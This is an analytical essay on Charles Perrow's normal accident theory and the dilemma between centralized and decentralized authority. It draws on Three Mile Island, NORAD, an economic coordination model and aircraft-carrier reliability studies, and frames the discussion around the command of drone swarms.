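# Perrow's centralization dilemma and the command of drone swarms

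## Complex interactions, tight coupling and drone swarms

Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents will sooner or later happen, despite care and good training, in any system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. The American sociologist Charles Perrow began work on the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and set it out in full in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. By interactive complexity, he meant that a system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. By tight coupling, he meant that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

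Perrow argued that tight coupling requires decisions at the top of an organization, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the trouble, and that an organization can hardly do both at once. Drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another on a shared task, raise this problem in an unusual form. Algorithms on each drone work out its movements, while a human commander sets the goals and authorizes force. Because both the commander and the drones seem to make decisions, a swarm can look like a way out of Perrow's problem, but it can also look like a clear case of it.

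### Three Mile Island

Normal accident theory began with a position paper on the Three Mile Island accident. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalled that he was asked for the paper in 1979 and soon decided that power, his usual subject, did not explain the accident. The paper went to the President's Commission that investigated the accident.

The accident began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. *Book Review*, Piccard's (2011) university review of Perrow's book, traces this to perhaps a cup of water that leaked past a seal and produced a false control signal. The turbine and reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a reactor core keeps giving off heat long after the chain reaction stops. Emergency pumps started up to remove that heat, but two valves that workers had closed during maintenance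 two days earlier blocked the water. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the crew. Pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling loop, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as designed, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because the light registered only the signal to close, not the valve's position.

Thirteen seconds into the accident, all four failures were in place: the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Perrow notes in *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article on the theory, that three of the four had happened before and that the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Only the light was new. Perrow (1981) explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that the utility had installed it as a cheap remedy after the same relief valve failed earlier in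 the same reactor.

Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. The crew could not see this directly because the reactor vessel had no water-level gauge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so designers had seen no need for one. The operators instead judged the level from the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure in the loop. Steam forming in the core pushed water up into that tank, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water. Instructors had taught the crew never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that can damage the plant and makes pressure hard to control. The operators therefore cut back the emergency water, and the core overheated and more than half of it melted. The NRC describes the accident as the most serious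 in the history of US commercial nuclear power, though the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

The President's Commission twice named inappropriate actions by the people who ran and supervised the plant as the major cause of the accident. Perrow called most such errors "retrospective", meaning that they become errors only once somebody has understood the accident. He reports a supporting remark by a member of the Commission, that operators have to decide whether to cut back the water before they can know that cutting it back is wrong. The Commission also found that the misunderstanding behind the operators' actions existed at the regulator, the utility and its suppliers, which makes it hard to blame the accident on a poor crew.

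A better objection to Perrow is that people had foreseen the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling water. The President's Commission noted that the reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and its crew closed a backup valve after about twenty minutes, so the incident did little harm. An engineer at the company that built both reactors pressed for clear instructions to operators more than a year before Three Mile Island, but none followed. On this evidence the accident was preventable in principle. Perrow replied that such warnings stand out from thousands of others only in hindsight, and that even the right memo would have helped only a crew that already knew what kind of accident it was facing. The reply is persuasive about the crew but less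 so about the company, which had months to act. In the theory, "unanticipated" therefore has to mean unanticipated by the people who must respond, even if an engineer elsewhere has warned of the problem.

### System accidents and the two variables

Perrow based his central distinction on cases like this. In a component-failure accident, parts fail "in an anticipated sequence", a phrase Piccard quotes from the book. For example, a wall gives way and the area behind it floods. A system accident happens when several failures interact in a way that designers and operators did not anticipate. "Normal" refers to the second type and means that the possibility of such an accident is inherent in the system, however rarely one occurs.

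System accidents are a small minority of accidents. Piccard cites Perrow's estimates for American nuclear plants, which filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. About a tenth of these events were accidents in Perrow's sense, meaning they damaged at least a whole subsystem, and perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents. Famous disasters are usually not system accidents either. Perrow counted Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima as management failures that complexity and coupling made worse but did not cause.

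Interactive complexity, the first of the two variables, is the degree to which parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a linear system, by contrast, one step leads to the next and a fault is visible where it occurs. *Accidents, Normal* gives an eight-item checklist for telling the two kinds of system apart, and several items concern layout. In a complex system, parts with unrelated jobs stand close together, subsystems connect with one another, and one component often serves several others. Perrow called this last feature a common-mode connection. It can lead to a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Piccard gives the example of a heat exchanger that cools one subsystem and warms another. If it breaks, both subsystems malfunction together and operators see a mixture of symptoms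 from the two.

Other items on the list are feedback loops, controls that influence one another, and materials or staff with few replacements. The remaining two are that operators often have only indirect information, as with the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island, and that they have a limited understanding of some processes. Complexity is a matter of degree, and the differences can be small. According to Piccard, Perrow roughly estimated that 90 percent of interactions might be linear in a system prone to system accidents, compared with 99 percent in a safer one.

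In a tightly coupled system, what happens in one part quickly affects the next. The process cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method leads to the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers have to provide any buffer, backup or substitute in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise one. The reactor at Three Mile Island was an extreme case of tight coupling. Perrow pointed out that its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other firms' designs. The design also had a commercial advantage, because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped.

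The two variables do not always go together. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in its note on the book, observes that many health care organizations would count as complex on Perrow's definition but that only hospitals would count as tightly coupled. Perrow laid the variables out as a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex along one axis and coupling from loose to tight along the other, which gives four cells:

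- A dam is linear and tightly coupled. When part of it fails, engineers can understand what is happening, but they may be unable to stop it, and the failure spreads to other parts.
- A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. System accidents belong mainly to this cell.
- An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled. A fault in the middle does not combine in some unexpected way with a fault near the end.
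- A university is complex and loosely coupled. Surprises are common there and even welcome, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.

The chart has no units, and readers can disagree about where a system belongs on it. Piccard, for example, treats the assembly line as tightly coupled because a breakdown that isn't corrected at once produces a long run of defective products. A system's position can also change. According to *Accidents, Normal*, air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible, and most systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled have since become less complex or less tightly coupled. A drone swarm's place on the chart therefore depends as much on its particular design as on the features of swarms in general.

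### What counts as a drone swarm

Specialists define a drone swarm more strictly than journalists, who tend to use the word for any large group of drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, insist that the units in a swarm must be able to coordinate their actions among themselves and respond to a changing environment. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, applies much the same test to two cases that fail it. In the light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, the drones flew a pattern that programmers had fixed beforehand and did not respond to one another. In a Turkish attack on a Syrian military convoy, which news reports described as a swarm, people flew the drones by remote control, so any coordination came from the pilots. She concedes that the line is not always clear, since one operator can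 now send commands to many drones at once through a single application.

Military usage has been looser. Haider and Schmidt (2022), two officers at a NATO air power centre, wrote in *Defining the Swarm* that the alliance had no agreed definition. They proposed one based on what an observer can see, which is several vehicles showing coordinated behaviour towards an objective. They had a good reason, since a soldier under attack cannot tell whether algorithms or pilots are steering the drones, and for defence it hardly matters. But the Olympic light show might well meet their definition, and Perrow's question depends on how the drones are controlled. The narrower sense is therefore the useful one here. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another through distributed control while carrying out a shared task.

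### Authority, control and diagnosis

In distributed control, the drones share the computation, and each acts on its own sensors and its neighbours' messages. Control can be more or less distributed. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe designs in which human orders go to one robot that acts as central controller, to several squad leaders, or to every robot in the swarm. They call these arrangements control and distinguish them from command, meaning the orders that humans give.

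"Decentralized" has two meanings. Roboticists call a swarm decentralized when no central computer dictates each unit's moves. Sociologists such as Perrow call an organization decentralized when the people closest to events may decide and act without asking, rather than leaving the important decisions to the top. A swarm could be wholly decentralized in the roboticist's sense while one officer at headquarters makes every important decision, and a junior officer with complete freedom of action could fly a group of drones from a single central computer. Someone who confuses the two meanings may wrongly conclude that a swarm settles Perrow's problem simply because its software has no centre.

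Perrow wanted authority near the events so that someone close to a failure could work out what was going wrong when no procedure covered it. Three Mile Island is an awkward example of this. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the whole core might have melted without the insight of a person who arrived about two hours into the accident. Witnesses gave conflicting accounts of whose idea it was to close the backup valve behind the stuck one, but the crew on duty had been free to close it all along and had not understood that they should. Perrow's case for decentralized authority depends on people having the ability to diagnose a failure as well as permission to act.

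In a swarm, the units closest to events are machines, and the human with authority may be far away. Can distributed control on the drones, together with one commander, provide both the central decisions that tight coupling requires and the local diagnosis that complexity requires?

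## Why Perrow thought one system cannot be both centralized and decentralized

Perrow gave a general reason to doubt that any organization can supply both central decisions and local diagnosis. His most compact statement of it is in *Accidents, Normal*, and it rests on three premises:

1. Tight coupling requires centralized authority. Processes run fast and in a fixed order, and only people at the top have a complete view of the system.
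2. Complex interactions require decentralized authority. Only operators lower down can make sense of small failures that combine in unexpected ways.
3. One system can hardly have both forms of authority at the same time.

If all three hold, a complex, tightly coupled system will lack a form of authority it needs, however its managers organize it.

Perrow hedged the last premise, writing in the encyclopedia article that it is "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for a system to be both centralized and decentralized. Piccard's summary of the 1984 book is firmer. He writes that it is unreasonable to expect any organization to meet both demands, so all nuclear plants will be "badly run" in one way or another. The difference matters because, if meeting both demands is only difficult, enough money and training may achieve it.

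Perrow also described an attempt to solve the problem, in a passage reproduced in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a reader's typed extracts from the 1999 edition. He and others wanted operators to obey orders quickly and without question, whether from superiors or from the procedures manual. They also wanted operators to diagnose unusual problems themselves, disregard the manual, and be free of distant superiors who had no daily experience of the system. They accepted that both were necessary, but "we could not find a way to have both". Perrow therefore counted the manual as a form of central authority, even though nobody at the top has to act when an operator follows it.

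### What each cell permits

Perrow's book contains both his chart of systems and a second chart on authority in a crisis. The first two premises determine most of the second chart's entries. They set no requirement for linear interactions or loose coupling, so neither property limits managers' choice between centralized and decentralized authority.

| Interactions and coupling | Some of Perrow's examples | Authority that fits |
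|---|---|---|
| Linear and tight | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Centralized. Failures take a course that planners can foresee, so nobody needs to improvise a diagnosis. |
| Complex and tight | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning | None. Coupling requires centralized authority and complexity requires decentralized authority. |
| Linear and loose | Assembly lines, post offices, trade schools | Either. There is time to ask a superior and little that needs working out. |
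| Complex and loose | Universities, mining, research firms, "military adventures" | Decentralized. People close to a problem have time to understand it and room to try something else. |

Perrow places early-warning networks and military expeditions in different cells. Only the early-warning network faces the full dilemma, presumably because a force in the field can wait, regroup or change its route. Under his theory, no single form of authority suits armed forces in general.

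Decentralized authority in a loosely coupled system has its own drawback. In his 1981 article, Perrow wrote that such systems avoid centralization and encourage innovation, and that their parts can be isolated and left to manage on their own. But loose coupling also makes it harder for warnings to spread. Each nuclear plant was tightly coupled inside but only loosely coupled to the rest of the industry, so news of the earlier incident in Ohio did not reach Three Mile Island. Perrow doubted that tighter links would help, because every plant would then receive every other plant's alarms.

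### The pull towards centralization

Perrow believed that designers and managers predictably resolve the dilemma in favour of centralization. *Accidents, Normal* reports a "fairly consistent finding" that risky systems had too much centralization and neglected the advantages of decentralization. He thought this was because designers and managers preferred to keep power at the centre, though he granted that immediate, centralized responses to failures had advantages.

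Project Mercury, the first American human spaceflight programme, illustrates the tendency. Drawing on Tom Wolfe's *The Right Stuff*, the 1999 edition describes a hierarchy of designers, ground controllers and, at the bottom, the subjects in the capsule. Ham, a chimpanzee, had no influence on his flight. The astronaut Alan Shepard could steady the capsule with its thrusters and press an abort button, which the designers could also have automated. In Wolfe's account, astronauts later gained more authority because the public had made heroes of them.

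The finding is less certain than Perrow's wording suggests, because his book draws largely on accounts of accidents. In *Accidents, Normal* he complains that investigators blame an accident on the conditions they find afterwards, without looking at plants that had the same conditions and no accident. The same complaint applies to his finding. To show that risky systems were too centralized, he would have needed to know how centralized other, equally risky systems were that ran without serious trouble.

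### Perrow's remedies

If the three premises are true, reorganizing a complex and tightly coupled system cannot make it safe. Perrow expected some people to try anyway by setting up highly centralized and authoritarian organizations, and he warned that this might be harmful. He added that beyond some point the burden of extracting obedience outweighs the benefits of organized activity.

His own remedies change the technology. *Accidents, Normal* recommends that society abandon systems with extensive catastrophic potential, scale them back sharply, or redesign them completely so that their interactions are more linear and failures do not spread. American power reactors show why this is expensive. To save money, utilities scaled up a design from the nuclear navy, which needed smaller reactors with a lower output. Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving but far less efficient. Some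 changes would cost less. For instance, Perrow saw no engineering need to put storage pools for spent fuel on top of nuclear plants, where a power failure could cause an accident in them.

In Perrow's view, a system could face the dilemma and still be worth running. Piccard describes a policy chart in which Perrow compared a system's catastrophic potential with the cost of replacing it. He placed nuclear power and nuclear weapons among the systems to abandon, and some marine transport and DNA research among those to restrict. Chemical plants are in the same complex and tightly coupled cell as nuclear plants, but he placed them among the systems to tolerate and improve. Looking back on the book, Perrow wrote only that a complex and tightly coupled system "perhaps" should not exist if it also had catastrophic potential.

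*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper by safety engineers that takes many of its examples from aerospace, calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic and argues that simpler, less tightly coupled designs can usually achieve the same goals. Perrow also wanted redesign, but he saw no clear solution without "massive redesign and accompanying inefficiencies", so the disagreement is mostly about how much efficiency would be lost.

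### Does tight coupling require central decisions?

Perrow supports his first premise with two reasons, speed and overview. Speed seems at first to favor letting the people on the spot decide, because a superior has to hear about a problem, understand it and send back an order, which takes longer than an operator needs to turn a valve. In Piccard's summary, speed favors local control because operators facing unpredictable interactions must be able to take "prompt and independent action". Researchers who study high-reliability organizations, which they say have very few serious failures in hazardous work, agree. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an overview of their work, includes decentralized authority among the principles of such organizations because it lets those closest to a danger respond rapidly.

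The need for speed is a reason to centralize only if the centre has made its decision beforehand. The 1999 edition gives the engineering argument for this, which is that people near a disturbance cannot act fast enough or understand enough. Designers should therefore give as many tasks as possible to machines, and managers should be able to tell operators exactly what to do. A safety valve that opens by itself carries out a decision a designer made years earlier, and does so faster than any operator could.

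But decisions made in advance cover only the failures that someone foresaw. The operators at Three Mile Island were following their training when they cut back the cooling water. After the accident, experts issued new instructions that favored keeping the water on. According to Perrow's 1981 article, these instructions proved dangerous when another plant followed them several months later, and the experts went back to something closer to the old rule.

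A better reason for having someone at the top decide during the emergency itself is that they can see the whole system. In a tightly coupled system, an action that helps one part can damage another, and a person who sees only the first part has no way to know. The 1999 edition gives an example from NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. A faulty 46-cent chip changed a zero to a 2 in a routine test message, and some command posts received a warning of incoming missiles. NORAD checked the warning against its satellites and radar, which had detected no launches. When the same alarm returned three days later, bomber crews started their engines, but NORAD again judged it false in less than three minutes.

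NORAD succeeded because it could check independent sources, but its own view was still incomplete. Headquarters knew what it had told its equipment to send but had no monitor showing what the equipment actually sent. The valve light at Three Mile Island similarly showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. People at the top of a tightly coupled system may well see more than anyone else in it, but Perrow's premise requires that they see the whole system.

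Most headquarters also depend on reports from below. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, built an economic model of a firm in which this dependence is total. The firm has two divisions, each with its own manager. The profit of the first division is

π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

Here d₁ and d₂ are the firm's decisions for the two divisions, and θ₁ is the local conditions that only the first manager can observe. K₁ is the most that the first division could earn. Its profit falls when its decision does not suit local conditions, and also when the two decisions do not match. δ sets how much coordination matters compared with local fit. The second division's profit has the same form, with its own local conditions θ₂.

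Each manager gives a weight λ to his own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's. At λ = ½ he cares about both equally, and at λ = 1 only about his own. Headquarters wants the highest total profit but does not observe either division's local conditions. Under centralization, the managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions. Under decentralization, they report to each other and then each make their own decision at the same time. In both cases, reports cost nothing and nobody can enforce honesty.

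Headquarters makes its decision for the first division by averaging its estimates of the local conditions θ₁ and θ₂, with a weight of (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ) on θ₁. If coordination does not matter, δ is zero, the weight is 1 and the decision depends only on the first division's conditions. As coordination becomes more important, the weight falls towards ½ and the decisions for both divisions approach the same compromise. A manager who expects this compromise overstates his local conditions to move the decision closer to what suits his division. When headquarters needs more coordination, it gives less weight to each manager's report in deciding for his division, so the managers exaggerate more and their reports become less informative.

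Between the two managers, the effect runs the other way. The more they both stand to lose from being out of step, the more each listens to the other and the less either gains by exaggerating. The model expresses the incentive as a factor b, which multiplies the true conditions to give the amount by which a manager would like to overstate them:

- Reports to headquarters: b = (2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ)
- Reports between managers: b = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ) / (λ(1 − λ) + δ)

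As δ grows, the first quantity rises and the second falls, and both approach 2λ − 1. Headquarters receives the better information whenever the managers are at all biased, but its advantage shrinks as coordination becomes more important.

The result contradicts a simple reading of Perrow's premise. If λ, the managers' bias towards their own divisions, is above ½ but below 17/28 (about 0.61), decentralization gives higher profits however important coordination is. With stronger bias, it still does better if coordination matters little enough. Centralization does better only when coordination is important and the managers are strongly biased. If the managers are not biased, the two do equally well.

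The profit formulas also indicate the size of these effects. When δ = 1, and losses are measured as a share of the total uncertainty about local conditions, a headquarters with perfect information would lose 0.40. If the managers care only about their own divisions, the loss is 0.46 under centralization and 0.50 under decentralization, so decentralization is clearly worse. If the managers are nearly aligned, with λ at 0.6, the losses are 0.421 and 0.420, and the choice hardly matters in this example.

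Alonso and colleagues point to General Motors as a firm that coordinated without centralizing. In 1923 Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, set up a General Technical Committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange information, while division managers kept their authority. Sloan recalled that the committee became known as a seminar. Such discussions are a reasonable way to coordinate car designs, but a reactor crew has no time for them in an emergency.

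The model leaves out time. Each manager sends one message, every message arrives, and the decisions follow at once. The economists state that their results do not depend on physical limits to communication. δ captures only part of tight coupling, since it measures how much the two decisions need to match and not how quickly anyone must make them. The model therefore tests the argument from overview but not the argument from speed. Headquarters in the model also has no observations of its own, unlike NORAD with its satellites and radar.

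Drones that run the same software towards the same goal have no division of their own to favour. That corresponds to λ = ½, where the two arrangements are equally good in the model. For a swarm, the choice would then depend on the time and the radio links that reports require. Team theory, an older approach in economics, is closer to this situation. It assumes that everyone shares a goal but that communicating or processing information takes time or other resources.

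Perrow's first premise, that tight coupling favours central decisions, is most convincing when the centre has a better overview than the people below it and can use it in time.

### Knowing and being allowed to act

Perrow's second premise is that people close to a failure understand it best and so should be free to act. The claim about their understanding fits poorly with the rest of his theory. In the 1999 edition he writes that the interactions in a normal accident are generally "incomprehensible" for some critical period. If the operators are as baffled as everyone else, their closeness is little reason to put them in charge. Perrow needs the more modest claim that they will probably understand the problem sooner than anyone else if they have some time and can depart from the manual.

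Sometimes an operator is close enough to the equipment to know at once what an unplanned interaction will do. Perrow gives the example of a crane operator who sees the crane failing and the load about to drop on a boiler.

The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* grazed a submerged wreck on its way up the Mississippi, tearing its hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. The crew felt only a slight jar. Oil leaked into the pump room and then into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew did not know the layout of that part of the ship well, and they sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. A trained fire crew later opened a door, met a series of explosions and gave up on that part of the ship because they believed it was full of explosive gas. In fact, three small, nearly empty gas tanks stored behind the door had burst in the heat. Everyone who misread the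 fire was on board, and no orders kept them from acting on their own judgment.

After the Ohio incident, some engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the Three Mile Island reactor, pressed for a warning to operators. They had the knowledge but lacked the authority. Perrow's 1981 article describes how their memo went to the division that dealt with customers, which had to review anything that might interrupt a plant's service. The engineers worried about damage to the core, while that division worried that extra water would overfill the pressurizer and keep the plant shut down. After months without an answer, one of the engineers' colleagues met the responsible manager at the water cooler and asked about the memo. The manager said something to the effect that there was no problem and hurried off to a meeting. The colleague could not tell which problem he meant and did not pursue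 it. The company sent out the warning only after the accident.

Each side at Babcock & Wilcox, without being stupid or dishonest, gave most weight to the risk that its own office handled, much like the biased managers in the economic model. An engineer with the authority to send the memo would have got the warning out, but a customer-service manager with the same authority might have sent the opposite advice.

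Even someone with knowledge and some authority may not share what he knows. One supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that he had believed there was significant core damage on the first morning. He told no one else at the plant, either on the phone or when he came in the next day. Others reportedly took until late on the second day or longer to reach the same conclusion. The supervisor said it would have made no difference if they had known, which Perrow found hard to believe.

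Decentralized authority therefore needs people who share what they know and have the skill and freedom to act on it. In some systems, no operator may have enough skill. In the 1999 edition, Perrow quotes an engineer who had studied a failure at his own chemical plant, where the link between fuel pressure and temperature could easily mislead an operator. The engineer wrote that somebody should modify a system if it needs "superhuman operators" to stay within safe limits.

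### What "at the same time" means

Perrow's third premise is false as a claim about whole organizations, because many centralize some decisions and delegate others, as General Motors did. Perrow describes operators at chemical plants who overrode the centralized automatic system, cut off parts of the plant from one another and shut down the affected parts by hand. He wrote that he did not know enough about the industry to say that being both centralized and decentralized was an expensive and continuous problem there, but he expected that it was. In expecting this, he concedes that an organization can be both, though with difficulty.

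The third premise is close to a truism when applied to a single decision, since an operator either needs permission to cut back the water or does not. A system could still centralize some decisions and leave others to the people on the spot, which works if the local decisions have only local effects. In a complex system they may affect other parts in ways that nobody planned. At Three Mile Island, the water level in the pressurizer looked like a matter for the control room crew but turned out to concern the whole reactor. Nobody can reliably divide the decisions in advance, because that would require anticipating the interactions that make the system complex. This is the best reason to take the premise seriously, but it holds only where local decisions can do serious damage elsewhere.

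An organization might also be centralized at one moment and decentralized at another. NORAD did something like this during the false alarms. Headquarters decided within minutes that no attack was under way and left the cause for later. After the second alarm it switched to a backup computer, so the search for the fault could take as long as necessary. NORAD could separate the two tasks because it could tell the warning was false without knowing why.

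The crew at Three Mile Island could not put off the diagnosis in the same way, because the right choice about the water depended on it. Switching between forms of authority is therefore most promising where some response is safe whatever the diagnosis. Someone must also recognize when to switch, and researchers who studied aircraft carriers claim that crews there can do this.

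## Organizations said to be both: aircraft carriers and air command

Research on high-reliability organizations began in the 1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers found both strict rank and wide local freedom on US Navy aircraft carriers. They thought Perrow's theory was well grounded but presented the carriers as an exception to it. In a passage reproduced in *Organizing for Reliability*, the organizational theorist Karl Weick, who later worked with one of the researchers, recalled that Perrow's proposal "encouraged counterpoint".

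### Flight operations at sea

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed two carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific, for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). An officer told them to picture a carrier as San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side. In the officer's description, aircraft take off and land at the same time and refuel with their engines running, live bombs lie around the deck, and many of the crew are twenty-year-olds new to aircraft.

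High crew turnover makes a carrier seem an unlikely place for reliable work. Half the officers leave each year and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months, whereas the other organizations in the study, a Californian electricity grid and US air traffic control, relied on long training and stable teams. The carrier's written procedures list mistakes to avoid but do not explain how to run the whole ship smoothly. New arrivals learn that on board, largely from chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists who spend long careers moving between similar ships.

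Officers planned the next day's flights mostly by arguing with one another, in person and by phone, where the researchers had expected a constant series of formal orders. Each officer resisted demands that would overstretch his own unit and pressed the other units for as much support as he could get. A superior settled the matter by direct order only when the officers deadlocked, which was rare. The researchers seldom saw anyone hoard information, which they attributed partly to the way the Navy rates its officers, who compete with one another but also suffer if the ship does badly. In the terms of Alonso and colleagues' economic model, these officers were managers with only a mild bias towards their own divisions, the condition under which decentralization does well.

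Landing an aircraft combines central direction with many local checks. The aircraft catches a cable with its hook, and an engine below deck absorbs the pull. Four teams in separate compartments each set one of the four engines by hand for the aircraft's weight and speed. A setting that is too heavy can tear out the hook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. People at two other stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen others around the ship may be listening in. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the words until something departs from the routine.

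By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 such landings, requiring about a million settings, without a recorded error that cost an aircraft. Experienced chiefs guessed that the whole US fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. But all four teams depend on the tower, so a mistake there could affect all of them. The other stations are there partly to catch such mistakes. The centre gives the instruction, and many people lower down are free to question it.

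These reports warrant some caution because the researchers were the Navy's guests, published in a Navy journal, and used their findings to argue for protecting the Navy's training time. They also said that their exposure to carrier operations was limited.

### Authority that shifts with the tempo

In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini sorted what the Berkeley team had seen into three patterns of authority. In routine work, people follow rank and standing procedure. When the tempo rises, as when many aircraft must launch and land in a short time, authority passes to whoever has the relevant skill, so a chief petty officer may direct a lieutenant. In an emergency, the crew carries out a rehearsed plan that assigns each person a job.

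A senior officer described these patterns to Rochlin and colleagues as "overlays" on the formal organization. Many officers changed roles several times in one busy day. Rank still mattered, because everybody knew who would decide if the informal process failed.

*Striving for safety*, a paper on communication and decisions in hazardous organizations, argues from control engineering that the authority to act should match the ability to observe. If only one person can see a disturbance, the system is often more stable when that person acts on it than when he reports it and waits for permission. On a busy deck, people of low rank have more and more of the relevant information, so authority should move towards them.

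The three patterns fit Perrow's dilemma less well than they first appear to. Skill overrides rank when the deck is busy but the work is still familiar. In an emergency, when Perrow thought local diagnosis mattered most, the crew falls back on a plan written beforehand, which he counted as central authority. The carrier studies are good evidence that an organization can switch quickly between forms of authority if its members have practised the switch. They contain much less about what a crew does when no plan fits the failure.

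### The right to stop

Trouble on a flight deck can develop too fast for anyone to ask a superior what to do. Rochlin and colleagues found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority, and in the right circumstances the duty, to suspend flight operations immediately. Superiors might review or criticize the decision afterwards, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong and often publicly congratulated those who were right.

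Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that a sailor may abort a landing but may do nothing else on his own authority, and that the conditions for aborting are fairly simple. These engineers, who found Perrow too pessimistic, are equally critical of the Berkeley researchers.

They are right, and the limit explains why the rule works. A sailor who sees a loose tool on the landing area does not need to know whether the aircraft would hit it, what damage that would do, or what else is happening on the ship. If he is wrong, the aircraft flies another circuit. He only has to notice that something is wrong, which is far easier than working out what it is. His decision also cannot easily conflict with another sailor's, since two calls to stop have the same effect as one.

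Engineers had to make it safe to call off a landing. On the straight decks of the 1940s, an aircraft that missed the cables ran into a barrier or into aircraft parked beyond it. The angled deck of the 1950s gave the pilot a clear path to accelerate and take off again. Carriers also usually keep a tanker in the air during landings in case an aircraft runs low on fuel. Both measures loosen the coupling during landing, a small example of the redesign Perrow wanted for dangerous technologies generally.

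The crew at Three Mile Island had no comparably safe choice. Even on a carrier, each unnecessary stop delays other flights. Rochlin and colleagues accept that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in war, when the Navy has to take risks it would avoid in peacetime. An abort command to a drone is not necessarily safe either, because its safety depends on what the drone does next.

### Central premises, local decisions

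The right to stop covers only a few decisions. Weick gave a more general answer to Perrow in his 1987 article *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability*. He argued that an organization first has to centralize, by training its members until they share the same assumptions about their work. It can then decentralize decisions, because people who share assumptions will tend to reach compatible decisions without consulting one another.

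Perrow himself had made a similar point in 1977. *You centralize so that you can decentralize* (2025), a management blog post by Leadership Reverie, quotes his article from that year: "You decentralize, we might say, by centralizing." He meant that the more bureaucratic an organization is, the more decisions it can leave to people lower down. Once managers have set the rules and hired people with standard training, they have narrowed what subordinates are likely to do and can leave them alone.

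This seems to answer Perrow's dilemma directly, but shared premises can be wrong. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators had been taught a wrong lesson about the pressurizer. If everyone has learned the same mistake, their judgment can fail in the same way at once (a common-mode failure), and nobody is likely to notice the mistake.

Weick's own article contains part of the remedy. According to the abstract in PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), he proposed that organizations increase their "human complexity" to match the complexity of their technology, mainly through better communication and suitable delegation. A group whose members notice different things will understand more of a complicated failure than one whose members think alike. But this is in tension with the case for common assumptions, because members must agree enough for their decisions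 to fit together while still differing enough for someone to question a premise they all share.

Rochlin and colleagues describe one way carriers maintain this balance. Young officers keep arriving with new ideas, while the older chiefs argue for tradition and experience, so the crew goes over even standard procedures again and again. The constant turnover protects the ship from complacency, but it also causes confusion, and the researchers admit that useful improvements often disappear before they can spread. It is less clear whether arguments between officers and chiefs would expose a mistaken premise that both sides held.

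### Are carriers Perrow's kind of system?

All this would count against Perrow only if carriers were complex and tightly coupled, and Dulac and colleagues argue that they are neither. They say the same of air traffic control. Its designers divided the sky into sectors that affect one another as little as possible, and limited how aircraft pass between them. Ample distance between aircraft gives controllers time to correct their mistakes, and different kinds of traffic use separate airspace. If a controller fails, a separate device on board can warn the pilots of an impending collision. On this account, air traffic control is safe because its designers followed Perrow's advice.

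The Berkeley researchers largely concede this point about air traffic control. Rochlin and colleagues note that controllers deliberately stay far from the limits of what is possible by following conservative fixed rules, such as five-mile intervals between aircraft.

They regard carriers as different because carriers work much closer to the limits. Dulac and colleagues answer that a carrier can usually delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere, at least in peacetime, when the studies took place. In bad weather it can cancel flights with little loss.

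The evidence on complexity is mixed. Dulac and colleagues quote La Porte and Consolini, who say that such organizations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". By that description, the Berkeley researchers seem to have excluded systems that are complex in Perrow's sense. But Rochlin and colleagues write that nobody, on the ship or off it, can know the content and order of every task. When the *Carl Vinson* introduced a computer system that needed almost complete information about how the ship worked, collecting that information was nearly impossible.

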